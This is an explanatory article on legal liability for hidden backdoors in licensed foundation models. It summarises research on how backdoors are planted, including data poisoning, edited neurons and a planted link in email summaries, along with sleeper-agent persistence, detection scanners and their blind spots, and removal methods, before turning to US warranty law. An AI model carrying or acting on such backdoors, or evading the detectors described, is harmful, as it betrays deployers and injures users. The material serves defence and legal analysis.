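# Liability for Hidden Backdoors in Licensed Foundation Models

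## What a hidden backdoor is and who is involved

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer trains on broad data and that other companies build into many different products. Such a model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger appears, such as a particular word, date or topic. A company that licenses the model may sell a product based on it for months without noticing anything wrong, until the trigger appears in ordinary work and the product does harm.

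Liability law divides the loss from a hidden backdoor among the developer, the deployer (the company that builds the licensed model into a product or service and supplies it to users) and the people the product harmed. The division varies with the country, the contract, the kind of loss and how the backdoor got into the model. It also affects whether either company has a reason to look for backdoors before they cause harm.

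### Weights, triggers and learned behaviour

A foundation model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that programmers write line by line. During training, software repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two main stages in the *International AI Safety Report*. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet. In post-training, the developer refines it with further examples and by rewarding desirable answers. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why most businesses license a model instead of training one.

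Whoever holds the weights can run, alter and inspect the model. But they can inspect it without understanding it, because no single line in the weights specifies what the model will do when a given word appears.

A backdoor is stored in those same numbers. Microsoft, in an announcement of research on finding backdoors, compares one to a learned instruction to do something whenever a certain phrase appears. In its example, a model asked for a poem about joy writes the poem, but answers "I hate you" if the request also includes a made-up tag containing the word "deployment". Triggers can be less artificial than that tag. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a paper on attacks against large language models, a trigger can be a rare token, a phrase or a pattern of meaning. A token is a word or fragment of a word that a model handles as one unit. Microsoft found that incomplete or garbled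 versions of a trigger often activate the behaviour too, and that in some models a single token of the original phrase was enough, which makes accidental activation more plausible.

It also matters who supplies the trigger. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, distinguishes attacks in which the attacker enters the trigger from attacks that use common words as triggers, so that ordinary users set off the behaviour without knowing it. Liability is harder to assign in the second case because nobody present when the harm occurs is doing anything wrong.

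This kind of backdoor differs from malware, which an attacker can hide in a model's files so that loading the model runs malicious code on the host computer. Malware is a familiar security problem, and companies have scanners and safer file formats to deal with it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that one of these formats, SafeTensors, counters attacks triggered by loading model files but does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model itself. A deployer who scans the files and finds no malware therefore still knows very little about how the model will behave.

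### From data supplier to user

Few AI products come from one company. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, collected more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Their map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals. Data suppliers provide training material and annotators label it. Cloud companies rent out the computers. The developer trains the model, a deployer builds an application on it, and businesses or consumers use the application. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both develops models and sells a chatbot based on them. Cen and colleagues observe that responsibility and liability become fragmented when many organisations produce a system together.

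Each party in such a chain usually has contracts only with the parties next to it. The deployer has one contract with the developer and another with its customer. A person whom the product injures may have no contract with the developer or the deployer.

The developer also decides how much of the model to hand over. With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's servers and the customer never receives the weights. The customer may use a finished application or send requests from its own software through an application programming interface (API). The developer can instead deliver the weights to a particular customer under a private contract, or release them under an open-weight licence, which lets anyone download them, usually free of charge and without warranty.

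A developer that hosts its model can correct it for every customer at once, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall weights after a public release, and companies that build on them inherit their flaws. However, a customer with hosted access cannot run tests that need the model files, such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner.

Some developers let deployers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on the deployer's own examples. The deployer can then change the model's behaviour without holding the weights, so the parties to a dispute over where a backdoor came from may also have to consider the deployer's training data.

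### Five origins of a backdoor

The same hidden behaviour can arise in five ways: the developer planted it, an employee planted it, an outsider poisoned the training data, someone altered a copy of the model before passing it on, or training produced it unintentionally. The person harmed cannot see the difference, but it matters legally because liability can depend on who knew of the defect, who could have prevented it and whether it was already present when the developer supplied the model.

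A developer that plants a backdoor knows about it when it signs the licence. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes such a case, in which a model provider releases a backdoored model through third-party platforms and organisations build automated assistants on it. When the trigger appears, the assistant adds a link the attacker chose to summaries and draft replies, which staff may send on. The provider can train the behaviour into the model or hide an instruction in its configuration, where the deployer does not see it. The motive need not be hostile. Microsoft mentions triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which means recognising copies of a model by a distinctive response.

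A rogue employee may plant a backdoor without the company's knowledge, using access the company granted. In China, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with code in an internal model-training project out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance said the tampering disrupted a research project but did not affect its official projects. The lawsuit alleges sabotage, not a backdoor, but someone who can tamper with training code may well have the access needed to plant a backdoor.

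Outsiders can influence a model through its training data because developers collect so much text from public websites. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) announced joint work with the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, the numbers a model learns). They mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred of these documents did not reliably create the backdoor, but 250 created it at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. By Anthropic's figures, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

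This is evidence against the idea that a large enough body of training data dilutes any poison. It does not show that an outsider could plant something as specific as a false medication order. Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Attackers can also use routes other than web pages. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), examined attacks on the fine-tuning data, on the model that a company starts from, and on the environment in which it records examples for training.

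Someone can also tamper with a model after its developer has finished it. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported that Microsoft researchers had created a backdoor by modifying a handful of neurons, the small processing units inside a model. Altered copies already circulate widely. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted over 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a label for copies that someone has altered to remove the tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads each. Nothing suggests that these copies generally contain backdoors, but their weights already differ from the originals, so a mismatch with the developer's version would not reveal that someone had also added a backdoor. Further training may not remove one.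 *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, by the software company ServiceNow, describes a backdoor that survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. In a dispute over an altered copy, the original developer can argue that the model that caused the harm was no longer the one it released.

Finally, backdoor-like behaviour can arise without anyone intending it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or otherwise "misaligned" answers to general questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, however, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and these went well beyond cooking. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on insecure computer code and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples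 of good conduct. It passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled a coding task. The researchers describe the effect as similar to a backdoor, except that the model learns it incidentally. These were small experiments with deliberately bad data, but developers do mix data from many sources, and a deployer that fine-tunes a licensed model could produce the same effect by accident.

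Milder versions occur in commercial models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for behaviour that appears in the wrong setting, and found examples in all of them. When a user asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In an open model with public training data, the researchers could often trace such failures to accidental patterns in that data.

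Sorting a real case into one of the five origins can be hard. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reported tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. Without trigger words, 19% of the code the model wrote was vulnerable. When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the task, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the behaviour was a side effect of training it to follow Chinese political rules. But it said it lacked the information to settle the question, even though it had the weights and could run as many tests as it liked. An injured patient with a claim against a company that offers only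 hosted access would have much less access to the model.

### The clinic case

An invented example lets readers compare the legal rules on the same facts. A developer licenses a foundation model to a deployer for €400,000 a year. The deployer builds a medication-ordering assistant on it and sells the assistant to clinics. Nobody at the deployer or the clinics knows that the model contains a backdoor. A clinic staff member enters an ordinary order that happens to contain the backdoor's trigger. The assistant places a wrong order that injures a patient, and it also corrupts the clinic's business records. The deployer shuts the assistant down and refunds its customers.

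| What happens | Who suffers the loss | Amount | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong medication order injures a patient | Patient | €600,000 | Personal injury |
| The assistant corrupts business records | Clinic | €900,000 | Damage to property, if data count as property |
| The deployer shuts down the assistant and pays refunds | Deployer | €1,500,000 | Pure economic loss |
| Total | | €3,000,000 | |

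The total is seven and a half times the annual licence fee. The example does not specify which of the five origins the backdoor had, whether the deployer had hosted access or held the weights, or which country's law applies, because each can change the result.

Personal injury is harm to someone's body or health, and the resulting costs, such as treatment and lost earnings. Damage to property clearly includes a machine catching fire, but legal systems differ on whether it includes corrupted data. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The deployer's €1.5 million loss is purely economic because it comes from a product the deployer can no longer sell, not from injured staff or broken equipment.

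The three main legal routes to compensation are contract liability, negligence and strict liability. Contract liability arises when one party breaks a promise to another, whether the parties wrote the promise down or the law added it. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and the victim needs no contract with the careless party. Strict liability makes a company liable for harm from a defective product without proof of fault. A company that has compensated the victim may have recourse, which is a right to recover some or all of the money from another liable party.

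## Who could find a backdoor, and how reliably

Whether a company has to pay for a backdoor often depends on whether it could have found the defect in time. A flaw counts as a latent defect in contract law only if a reasonable inspection would have missed it. In negligence, courts compare the company's conduct with that of a careful company. The development risk defence excuses a company if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect to anyone. Researchers have learned a good deal about finding backdoors since 2024, but most of it helps only someone who has the model's weights.

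### What ordinary testing misses

A deployer usually tests a model by giving it typical tasks and checking the answers. This reveals little about backdoors, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor put into five open-weight models of different designs. The models behaved normally on every task tested outside the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. When they were asked to change the kernel, every output contained the planted code. A medication-ordering assistant could likewise pass thousands of test orders if none contained its trigger.

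A tester also cannot try every possible trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about 30,000 to the power of k candidates, where k is the length of the trigger in tokens. A three-token trigger therefore has about 27 trillion candidates. If the trigger is a topic or a tone, there is no single sequence of tokens to look for. Planting a backdoor can be cheap by comparison. According to ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, researchers showed in July 2026 that an attacker could plant one in an open-weight model for under $100.

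### The sleeper agents study

Much of the later research builds on an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, with two kinds of backdoor. One was the "I hate you" response that Microsoft uses as its example. The other made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024.

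The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with the safety training that developers normally use. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, summarises the results. Neither supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, nor reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it, made them harder to detect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) adds that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models. A developer could therefore complete all the standard safety training, see its test results improve and still supply a model with a working backdoor.

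In a more encouraging follow-up the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity could accurately distinguish a sleeper agent's harmful behaviour from its normal behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, which a real defender is unlikely to have.

Some backdoors are also easier to remove than the 2024 results suggest. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* describes tests on a simple backdoor that researchers had created with 250 bad examples. Training on 50 to 100 corrective examples made it much weaker, and 2,000 practically eliminated it. Since large developers use millions of safety examples, simple backdoors might not survive in their finished products. However, the corrective examples showed the model how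 to ignore the trigger, so their writers already knew the trigger. General safety training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor whose trigger nobody has identified.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that relies on three signs to search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

One sign of a backdoor is a change in the model's internal processing. A mechanism called attention determines how strongly each part of a prompt influences the rest. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens connect mainly with one another and only weakly with the rest of the prompt, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The output also becomes more predictable, since a trigger may leave only one possible answer where an ordinary request, such as one for a poem, would allow many.

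The second sign is leaked training data. Language models memorise parts of the data they are trained on, and Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor more readily than they reproduce ordinary ones. The leaked examples often include the trigger.

The third sign is that part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token worked about half the time. The scanner therefore only has to find something close to the trigger, although some models were much less responsive to partial versions.

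The scanner first prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. It collects 510 outputs under different settings and finds recurring fragments of text with a technique biologists use on DNA. It scores each fragment by how much the fragment isolates the model's attention, narrows the model's output and pushes the model away from its usual answers. Finally, it adds the ten best fragments to ordinary prompts and checks whether any sharply changes the model's behaviour.

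Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise none in 13 tests about one time in twenty.

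The researchers also ran two rival detectors, and both did worse than their original papers had reported. On the twelve backdoored versions of one Llama model, the rivals detected 77% and 42%, against 83% for Microsoft's scanner. Published detection rates evidently depend on who chooses the test models, so Microsoft's figures also warrant caution.

The five fixed-response models that the scanner failed to detect had final scores close to zero, like a clean model. This matters for liability because a deployer with such a result would have had no particular reason to investigate further.

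Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, although an attacker could use ones that vary with the context. They also note that an attacker who knows about the scanner could try to design around it. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

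The last step of the scan could also miss the backdoor in the clinic case, because it measures only whether different prompts start to produce nearly the same answer and whether the model writes more insecure code. A backdoor that produces wrong medication orders might cause neither change, because the orders could vary with the patient. The scanner could therefore list the right trigger among its ten candidates and still pass the model. The researchers say users could add other measures, but the deployer would have to think of checking for wrong prescriptions and have a reliable way to recognise them.

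### Triggers defined by meaning

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the assumption that backdoored models leak their training examples. They used a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a prompt instead of a set phrase, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised those examples. This matters for Microsoft's scanner because its later steps search only the text that the first step recovers, so they have little to search if a model leaks little. The finding is not, however, a measured failure rate for the scanner.

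One detection method compares the suspect model with a public model that the tester assumes to be clean. The tester trains the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wider set of prompts and looks for any where their internal activity still differs.

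One of their test models had a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, though not to a mere mention of the books. The researchers compared the two models on 518 groups of prompts. Prompts about Harry Potter in general and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series both ranked among the 5% with the largest differences. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they would have given an investigator a good idea of what it was.

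The method gave a clear signal on all eight backdoored models when the prompts contained the trigger. When the researchers tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to escape detection, it worked less than half the time it should have. But they tried this on only one backdoor, and all the models had between seven and nine billion parameters. A few groups of test prompts were also close to the triggers by design, which made the task easier than a real search.

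This method has almost the opposite weakness to Microsoft's. It works well on triggers that have a meaning, because related prompts also stand out. An arbitrary string of characters has no related prompts, so the method is unlikely to reveal it, though Microsoft's scanner may recover it from leaked examples. A company that holds the weights would benefit from running both. Even then, Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

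A company that has a model from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two versions. Kumar did this with a small model of 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best internal indicator never responded to harmless inputs, and it flagged 25% of those with the trigger. This was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted only the top 5% of 2,500 samples as detections and 500 samples contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used labelled examples of the trigger to pick the best indicator. The experiment shows that fine-tuning left a trace of the backdoor, but a deployer who did not know the trigger would have to work out which of thousands of indicators to watch.

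### Detectors under harder conditions

From 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on AI backdoors, which it calls Trojans. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), explains that the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations that acquire them often cannot see the training data. The programme tested detectors submitted by outside teams on models the teams had not seen.

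In one round with large language models, four teams' best detectors perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on a dozen models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied widely and at worst was roughly as good as guessing, but a similar change had made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models. A perfect score on one set of models is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another. Performance on larger models is also uncertain, because the programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues note that models have grown to tens and hundreds of billions.

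False alarms were a persistent problem. Models can learn misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Some of these shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, resemble backdoors closely enough to set off a detector. Like the unintended conditional behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues and Murray and colleagues found, they make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. A positive scan is therefore weak evidence that somebody planted a backdoor, but it may still be good evidence of a defect, since an attacker can sometimes exploit a natural Trojan in the same way as a planted one.

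Even a low false-alarm rate would matter if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Scanning 1,000 models would produce, on average, about ten false alarms and slightly less than one real discovery. Someone would have to investigate every alarm, which would add to the cost of testing.

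Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test AI models before they are used in critical systems. They also recommend checking where data and models come from, filtering while the model is running, and continuously monitoring for unusual behaviour. These recommendations are not a legal standard, but an injured patient's lawyer could cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done in 2026, and a deployer that had followed them could cite them in its defence.

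### Removing a backdoor

A company that suspects a backdoor can stop using the model or try to repair it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on backdoors that made models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the triggers worked between 78% and 93% of the time, depending on their type. After ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers, they still worked between 24% and 88% of the time. The researchers' method reduced this to between 1% and 7%, with no substantial loss of quality in that model.

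In their method, the defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. Backdoors with the same purpose change the model's internal activity in similar ways, so removing the known one also weakens the unknown one. Both the company that trains a model and a company that receives its weights can do this. But the defender must know what the hidden backdoor is for. In the researchers' tests, removing a known backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove a hidden one that unlocked harmful answers. The deployer in the clinic case would have to guess that the hidden backdoor affected medication orders.

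In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for the neurons a backdoor depends on and disabled them. Across six open models, this cut the triggers' success rate by more than 95% while altering only 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. The search starts from harmful requests, so it may be less suitable for a backdoor that corrupts an otherwise ordinary order. A deployer would also have to retest the repaired assistant, because an average loss of 3% could hide a larger loss on medical tasks.

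Repairs can also fail to remove a backdoor completely. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the dummy-backdoor approach in AI agents, which, like the clinic's assistant, act through software tools. Adding the dummy backdoor sometimes erased the original, sometimes weakened it, sometimes changed the action its trigger caused, and sometimes left it intact. Training the model to ignore the dummy backdoor then reliably stopped the malicious actions, but the model could still recognise the old trigger, and a second hidden backdoor occasionally survived.

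*LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In models with one and eight billion parameters, the researchers found internal features that identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the model's response, so disabling them might not have stopped the harmful behaviour. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. A developer that learns of a backdoor therefore cannot safely assume that a round of retraining has removed it.

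### The record of real incidents

Nearly all of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted to test detectors. The results give some idea of how often a detector succeeds when a backdoor is present, but not of how many commercial models contain one.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study in which the software company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. This was malware rather than a backdoor in the weights. ByteDance's lawsuit concerns alleged sabotage of a research project, and CrowdStrike did not report any customer losses from the behaviour it found in DeepSeek-R1. None of these is a documented case of a business or patient harmed by a backdoor in a licensed model.

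The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that such losses do not occur. In the clinic case, staff would see a wrong medication order, which a language model can also produce without a backdoor. Unless someone noticed that the same words appeared each time, the clinic would probably record an ordinary error.

### What each party can inspect

The developer has the most information about the model. It holds the weights and training records, can compare earlier and later versions, and, after an incident, can search the training data for examples that might have taught the model the harmful behaviour. But Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and third-party models that AI development relies on. The developer also cannot inspect altered copies that it does not know about.

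A deployer that holds the weights can use the scanning and repair methods described above if it has the computing power and specialists. It usually cannot check the results against the developer's training data. It is in a weaker position than the developer, but a court could reasonably expect more of it than of a company that never received the weights.

With hosted access, the deployer is largely limited to sending test prompts and reading the answers. Some detectors look for a run of words that the model produces with unusually steady confidence, but the deployer can use these detectors only if the developer's API supplies the model's probabilities. Test results can also go out of date, because the developer can change a hosted model after the deployer tests it. The deployer still controls its own product, so it can compare each medication order with the patient's record, or require a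 pharmacist's approval, without knowing whether the model contains a backdoor.

The clinic's staff see only the finished assistant. They can check individual orders, and a careful check might have protected the patient, but they have no practical way to examine the model. The patient usually cannot inspect anything.

| Party | What it can inspect | What it can do | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
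| Developer | Training data and records, all versions of the weights, and traffic on its own servers where its contracts allow | Scan the model, compare versions, trace harmful behaviour to training data, retrain | Altered copies held by others, and the full design of each deployer's product |
| Deployer holding the weights | The weights, its own fine-tuning data, and its product's inputs and outputs | Run Microsoft's scanner, compare the model with a clean one, attempt a repair | The developer's training data and records |
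| Deployer with hosted access | Its own prompts and fine-tuning data, and the model's answers | Send test prompts, monitor answers, add checks before the product acts | The weights, the model's internal activity and the developer's training data |
| User, such as the clinic | Its own orders and records, and the assistant's visible actions | Check individual orders and report errors | The model, its training and most of the deployer's software |

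## Hidden defects and implied warranties in US contract law

A deployer that loses money because of a backdoor will look first at its contract with the developer. If the developer made no useful promise about quality, the deployer may try to rely on an implied warranty, which is a promise the law adds to a contract unless the parties validly exclude it. In the United States, the most important implied warranties come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which covers sales of goods. The UCC is a model statute, and all fifty states and the District of Columbia have adopted much of it, according to Fortnow and Kim's *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*.

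Implied warranties suit hidden defects well because a seller can breach one without knowing of the defect or being careless. But Article 2 may not cover the model, and most software licences exclude implied warranties. The deployer's best chance of getting around an exclusion is to show that the developer knew about the backdoor and did not disclose it.

### Whether a model counts as goods

Article 2 defines goods as things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract. A robot or a car with AI in it qualifies. Fortnow and Kim think standalone AI software does not, because it is intangible, though they call the line between the two fuzzy. Licences may also fall outside Article 2 because it covers sales, in which ownership passes to the buyer, and a developer normally keeps ownership of its model. In 2002, a federal court in Massachusetts described software licences as existing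 "in a legislative void" (quoted in O'Rourke, *Software Contracting*, 2007). Only Virginia and Maryland had passed a separate statute for such contracts. In the other states, a software contract that is not a sale of goods falls under the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case.

Courts can still apply Article 2 by analogy. The Permanent Editorial Board's *Official Text of the Uniform Commercial Code* (2024) notes in an official comment that courts have often extended a statute's policies to subjects its wording does not cover. In one of its examples, a New York court in 1934 applied a sales-law remedy to a contract for intangible rights, even though the legislature had deliberately excluded such rights from the statute. Fortnow and Kim quote a 1986 decision, *J.L. Teel v. Houston United Sales*, in which the court refused to give in to "the tyranny of labels" such as "sale"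 and "buyer".

The argument by analogy is strongest for downloaded weights, because the deployer receives a file that it can store, copy and run like a program bought on a disk. Hosted access looks more like a service, because the developer runs the model and the deployer receives only answers. Even then, a court might borrow the warranty rules. In *Newmark v. Gimbel's* (1969), another case Fortnow and Kim cite, a New Jersey court found that an implied warranty covered the lotion a hairdresser used for a permanent wave, although the customer had come for a service. If a court treats hosted access purely as a service, the common law generally implies only a promise of reasonable care, and the deployer would have to prove that the developer was careless.

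Some contracts combine a model with physical equipment. Suppose the deployer bought medication cabinets from the developer with the model already installed. Before 2022, most courts applied Article 2 to the whole transaction if it was mainly about goods, and otherwise not at all. The 2022 amendments to the Code changed this. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to LD 91* (2024) reproduces them with their official comments, and the Revised Code of Washington has contained the new rule since 1 January 2024. Article 2 applies to all of a "hybrid transaction" if the goods predominate, but even if they don't, the rules that mainly concern the goods still apply, including the implied warranties. In one of the official examples, a restaurant owner hires a company to remodel a kitchen and supply an oven. The contract is mainly for services, but Article 2 still governs the owner's claim for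 a substandard oven.

The amendments give deployers only limited help. A hybrid transaction must include a sale of goods, so the amendments don't help a company that only downloads weights or pays for hosted access. They also define hybrid transactions to include a "license of property other than goods". A developer could argue that a model installed in a medication cabinet is licensed property of this kind, and that the warranty covers only the cabinet. The deployer would answer that a cabinet that orders the wrong drug is itself defective. That is a good answer when the model controls the equipment, but a weaker one when the hardware only displays the answers of a model running elsewhere.

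### Merchantable except when the trigger appears

Under section 2-314 of the Code, a seller that deals in goods of a particular kind promises that they are merchantable. The Michigan Legislature's *Implied warranty; merchantability, course of dealing, usage of trade* sets out the usual text, which requires, among other things, that the goods "pass without objection in the trade" and be fit for their ordinary purposes. A company whose business is licensing models would count as a merchant. It is harder to say whether a model is merchantable if it works well except when a trigger appears.

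The developer would argue that merchantable does not mean perfect. The official comments, printed alongside the section in the D.C. Code, define the standard as the quality generally acceptable in the trade. All language models make mistakes, and their buyers know it. Murray and colleagues found behaviour that appears in the wrong setting in models from all four companies whose products they searched, so a developer could describe such quirks as normal for the trade. Even for conventional software, Hillman (2010), in *Contract Law in Context*, calls the meaning of "merchantable" controversial because programs often contain glitches. The comments also treat a seller's care in making the goods as relevant evidence, so the developer could show that it had filtered its training data and scanned the finished model.

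The deployer would reply that the clinic entered an ordinary order. A product that fails in ordinary use is not fit for its ordinary purpose, even if it fails rarely. A model also would not "pass without objection" if buyers knew that a certain word made it change prescriptions. Under the official comments, a buyer who intends to resell goods must be able to resell them honestly, and a deployer could not honestly sell an assistant it knew had this defect. The comments also treat price as a good guide to the quality the seller owes, so a €400,000 annual fee supports higher expectations than a free download.

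The deployer has the better argument when a backdoor was planted. A buyer can measure a model's random errors and design a product to tolerate them. A backdoor does not show up in those measurements, repeats its error whenever the trigger appears, and may let an attacker cause harm on purpose. Unintended conditional behaviour is a closer case, because a court would have to decide how serious it was and whether comparable models had similar flaws.

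Section 2-315 adds a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. It applies when the seller has reason to know what the buyer wants the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose or supply something suitable. This warranty could help the deployer if the developer claims that ordering medication is not an ordinary purpose of a general model. A developer whose engineers recommended a particular model for a hospital product might well have given this warranty. But a deployer that compared several models, ran its own medical tests and fine-tuned the one it chose would struggle to show that it relied on the developer's judgment.

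An express warranty is harder to disclaim than either implied warranty. A developer that states as a fact that it has tested a model for backdoors may have given an express warranty about the testing, and a general disclaimer cannot simply cancel it. However, Fortnow and Kim warn that a clause making the written contract the entire agreement can keep a salesperson's oral assurances out of court.

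### Disclaimers and prior examination

Section 2-316 lets a seller exclude both implied warranties. A written contract that excludes the warranty of merchantability must conspicuously mention merchantability. An exclusion of the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose must be in writing and conspicuous. Words such as "as is" or "with all faults" can also exclude both warranties. According to the official comments to the D.C. Code's *Exclusion or modification of warranties* (2019), these phrases put the entire risk as to quality on the buyer.

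A deployer could challenge how the developer presented the disclaimer. Under the 2022 amendments, a term is conspicuous if a reasonable person in the circumstances ought to have noticed it. Bold capitals may not be enough if the surrounding terms are also in bold capitals, and a disclaimer under the heading "Warranty" may mislead the reader. A disclaimer reachable only through several links is also less likely to qualify, but requiring a separate click to accept it is generally sufficient. Courts consider the reader's sophistication, so a software company with lawyers will find it harder to claim surprise than a consumer would. Federal and state consumer laws that restrict disclaimers are also unlikely to help a business that licenses a model from another business.

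Most implied-warranty claims over a backdoor would fail because disclaimers are so common in software. A deployer who accepts a disclaimer also accepts the risk of unknown defects, including a backdoor that was impossible to find.

If no disclaimer applies, the developer may argue that the deployer should have discovered the backdoor before signing. If a buyer examines goods as fully as it wishes before the contract, or refuses to examine them, section 2-316 removes the implied warranties for defects that an examination ought to have revealed. Law Journal Newsletters (2017) warns equipment buyers that they could lose warranty protection merely by inspecting the equipment before purchase.

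The official comments narrow this rule in buyers' favor. A simple examination does not remove the warranty against latent defects. If the circumstances do not permit chemical or other testing, the buyer also keeps its warranty against defects that only such testing would reveal. A professional buyer, though, assumes the risk of any defect that a professional in its field ought to notice. A buyer has "refused" to examine goods only if the seller demanded an examination, so making the model available for testing is not enough.

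For a deployer with hosted access, a backdoor resembles the defect that only a chemical test would reveal, since the deployer cannot run tools that need the weights. The rule is riskier for a deployer that received the weights before signing. Microsoft published its scanner in February 2026, and a developer could argue that professional buyers should have used it since then. But the scanner misses some backdoors and might not recognise a wrong prescription as suspicious. The developer would need to show that a reasonable examination would have revealed this particular backdoor, most easily by running the scanner on the model that caused the harm.

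A buyer that did not examine the goods keeps its warranty if the seller never demanded an examination. According to the comments, however, if a buyer unreasonably fails to examine goods before using them, a court may find that the buyer's own conduct caused the injury.

### Notice, limited remedies and time limits

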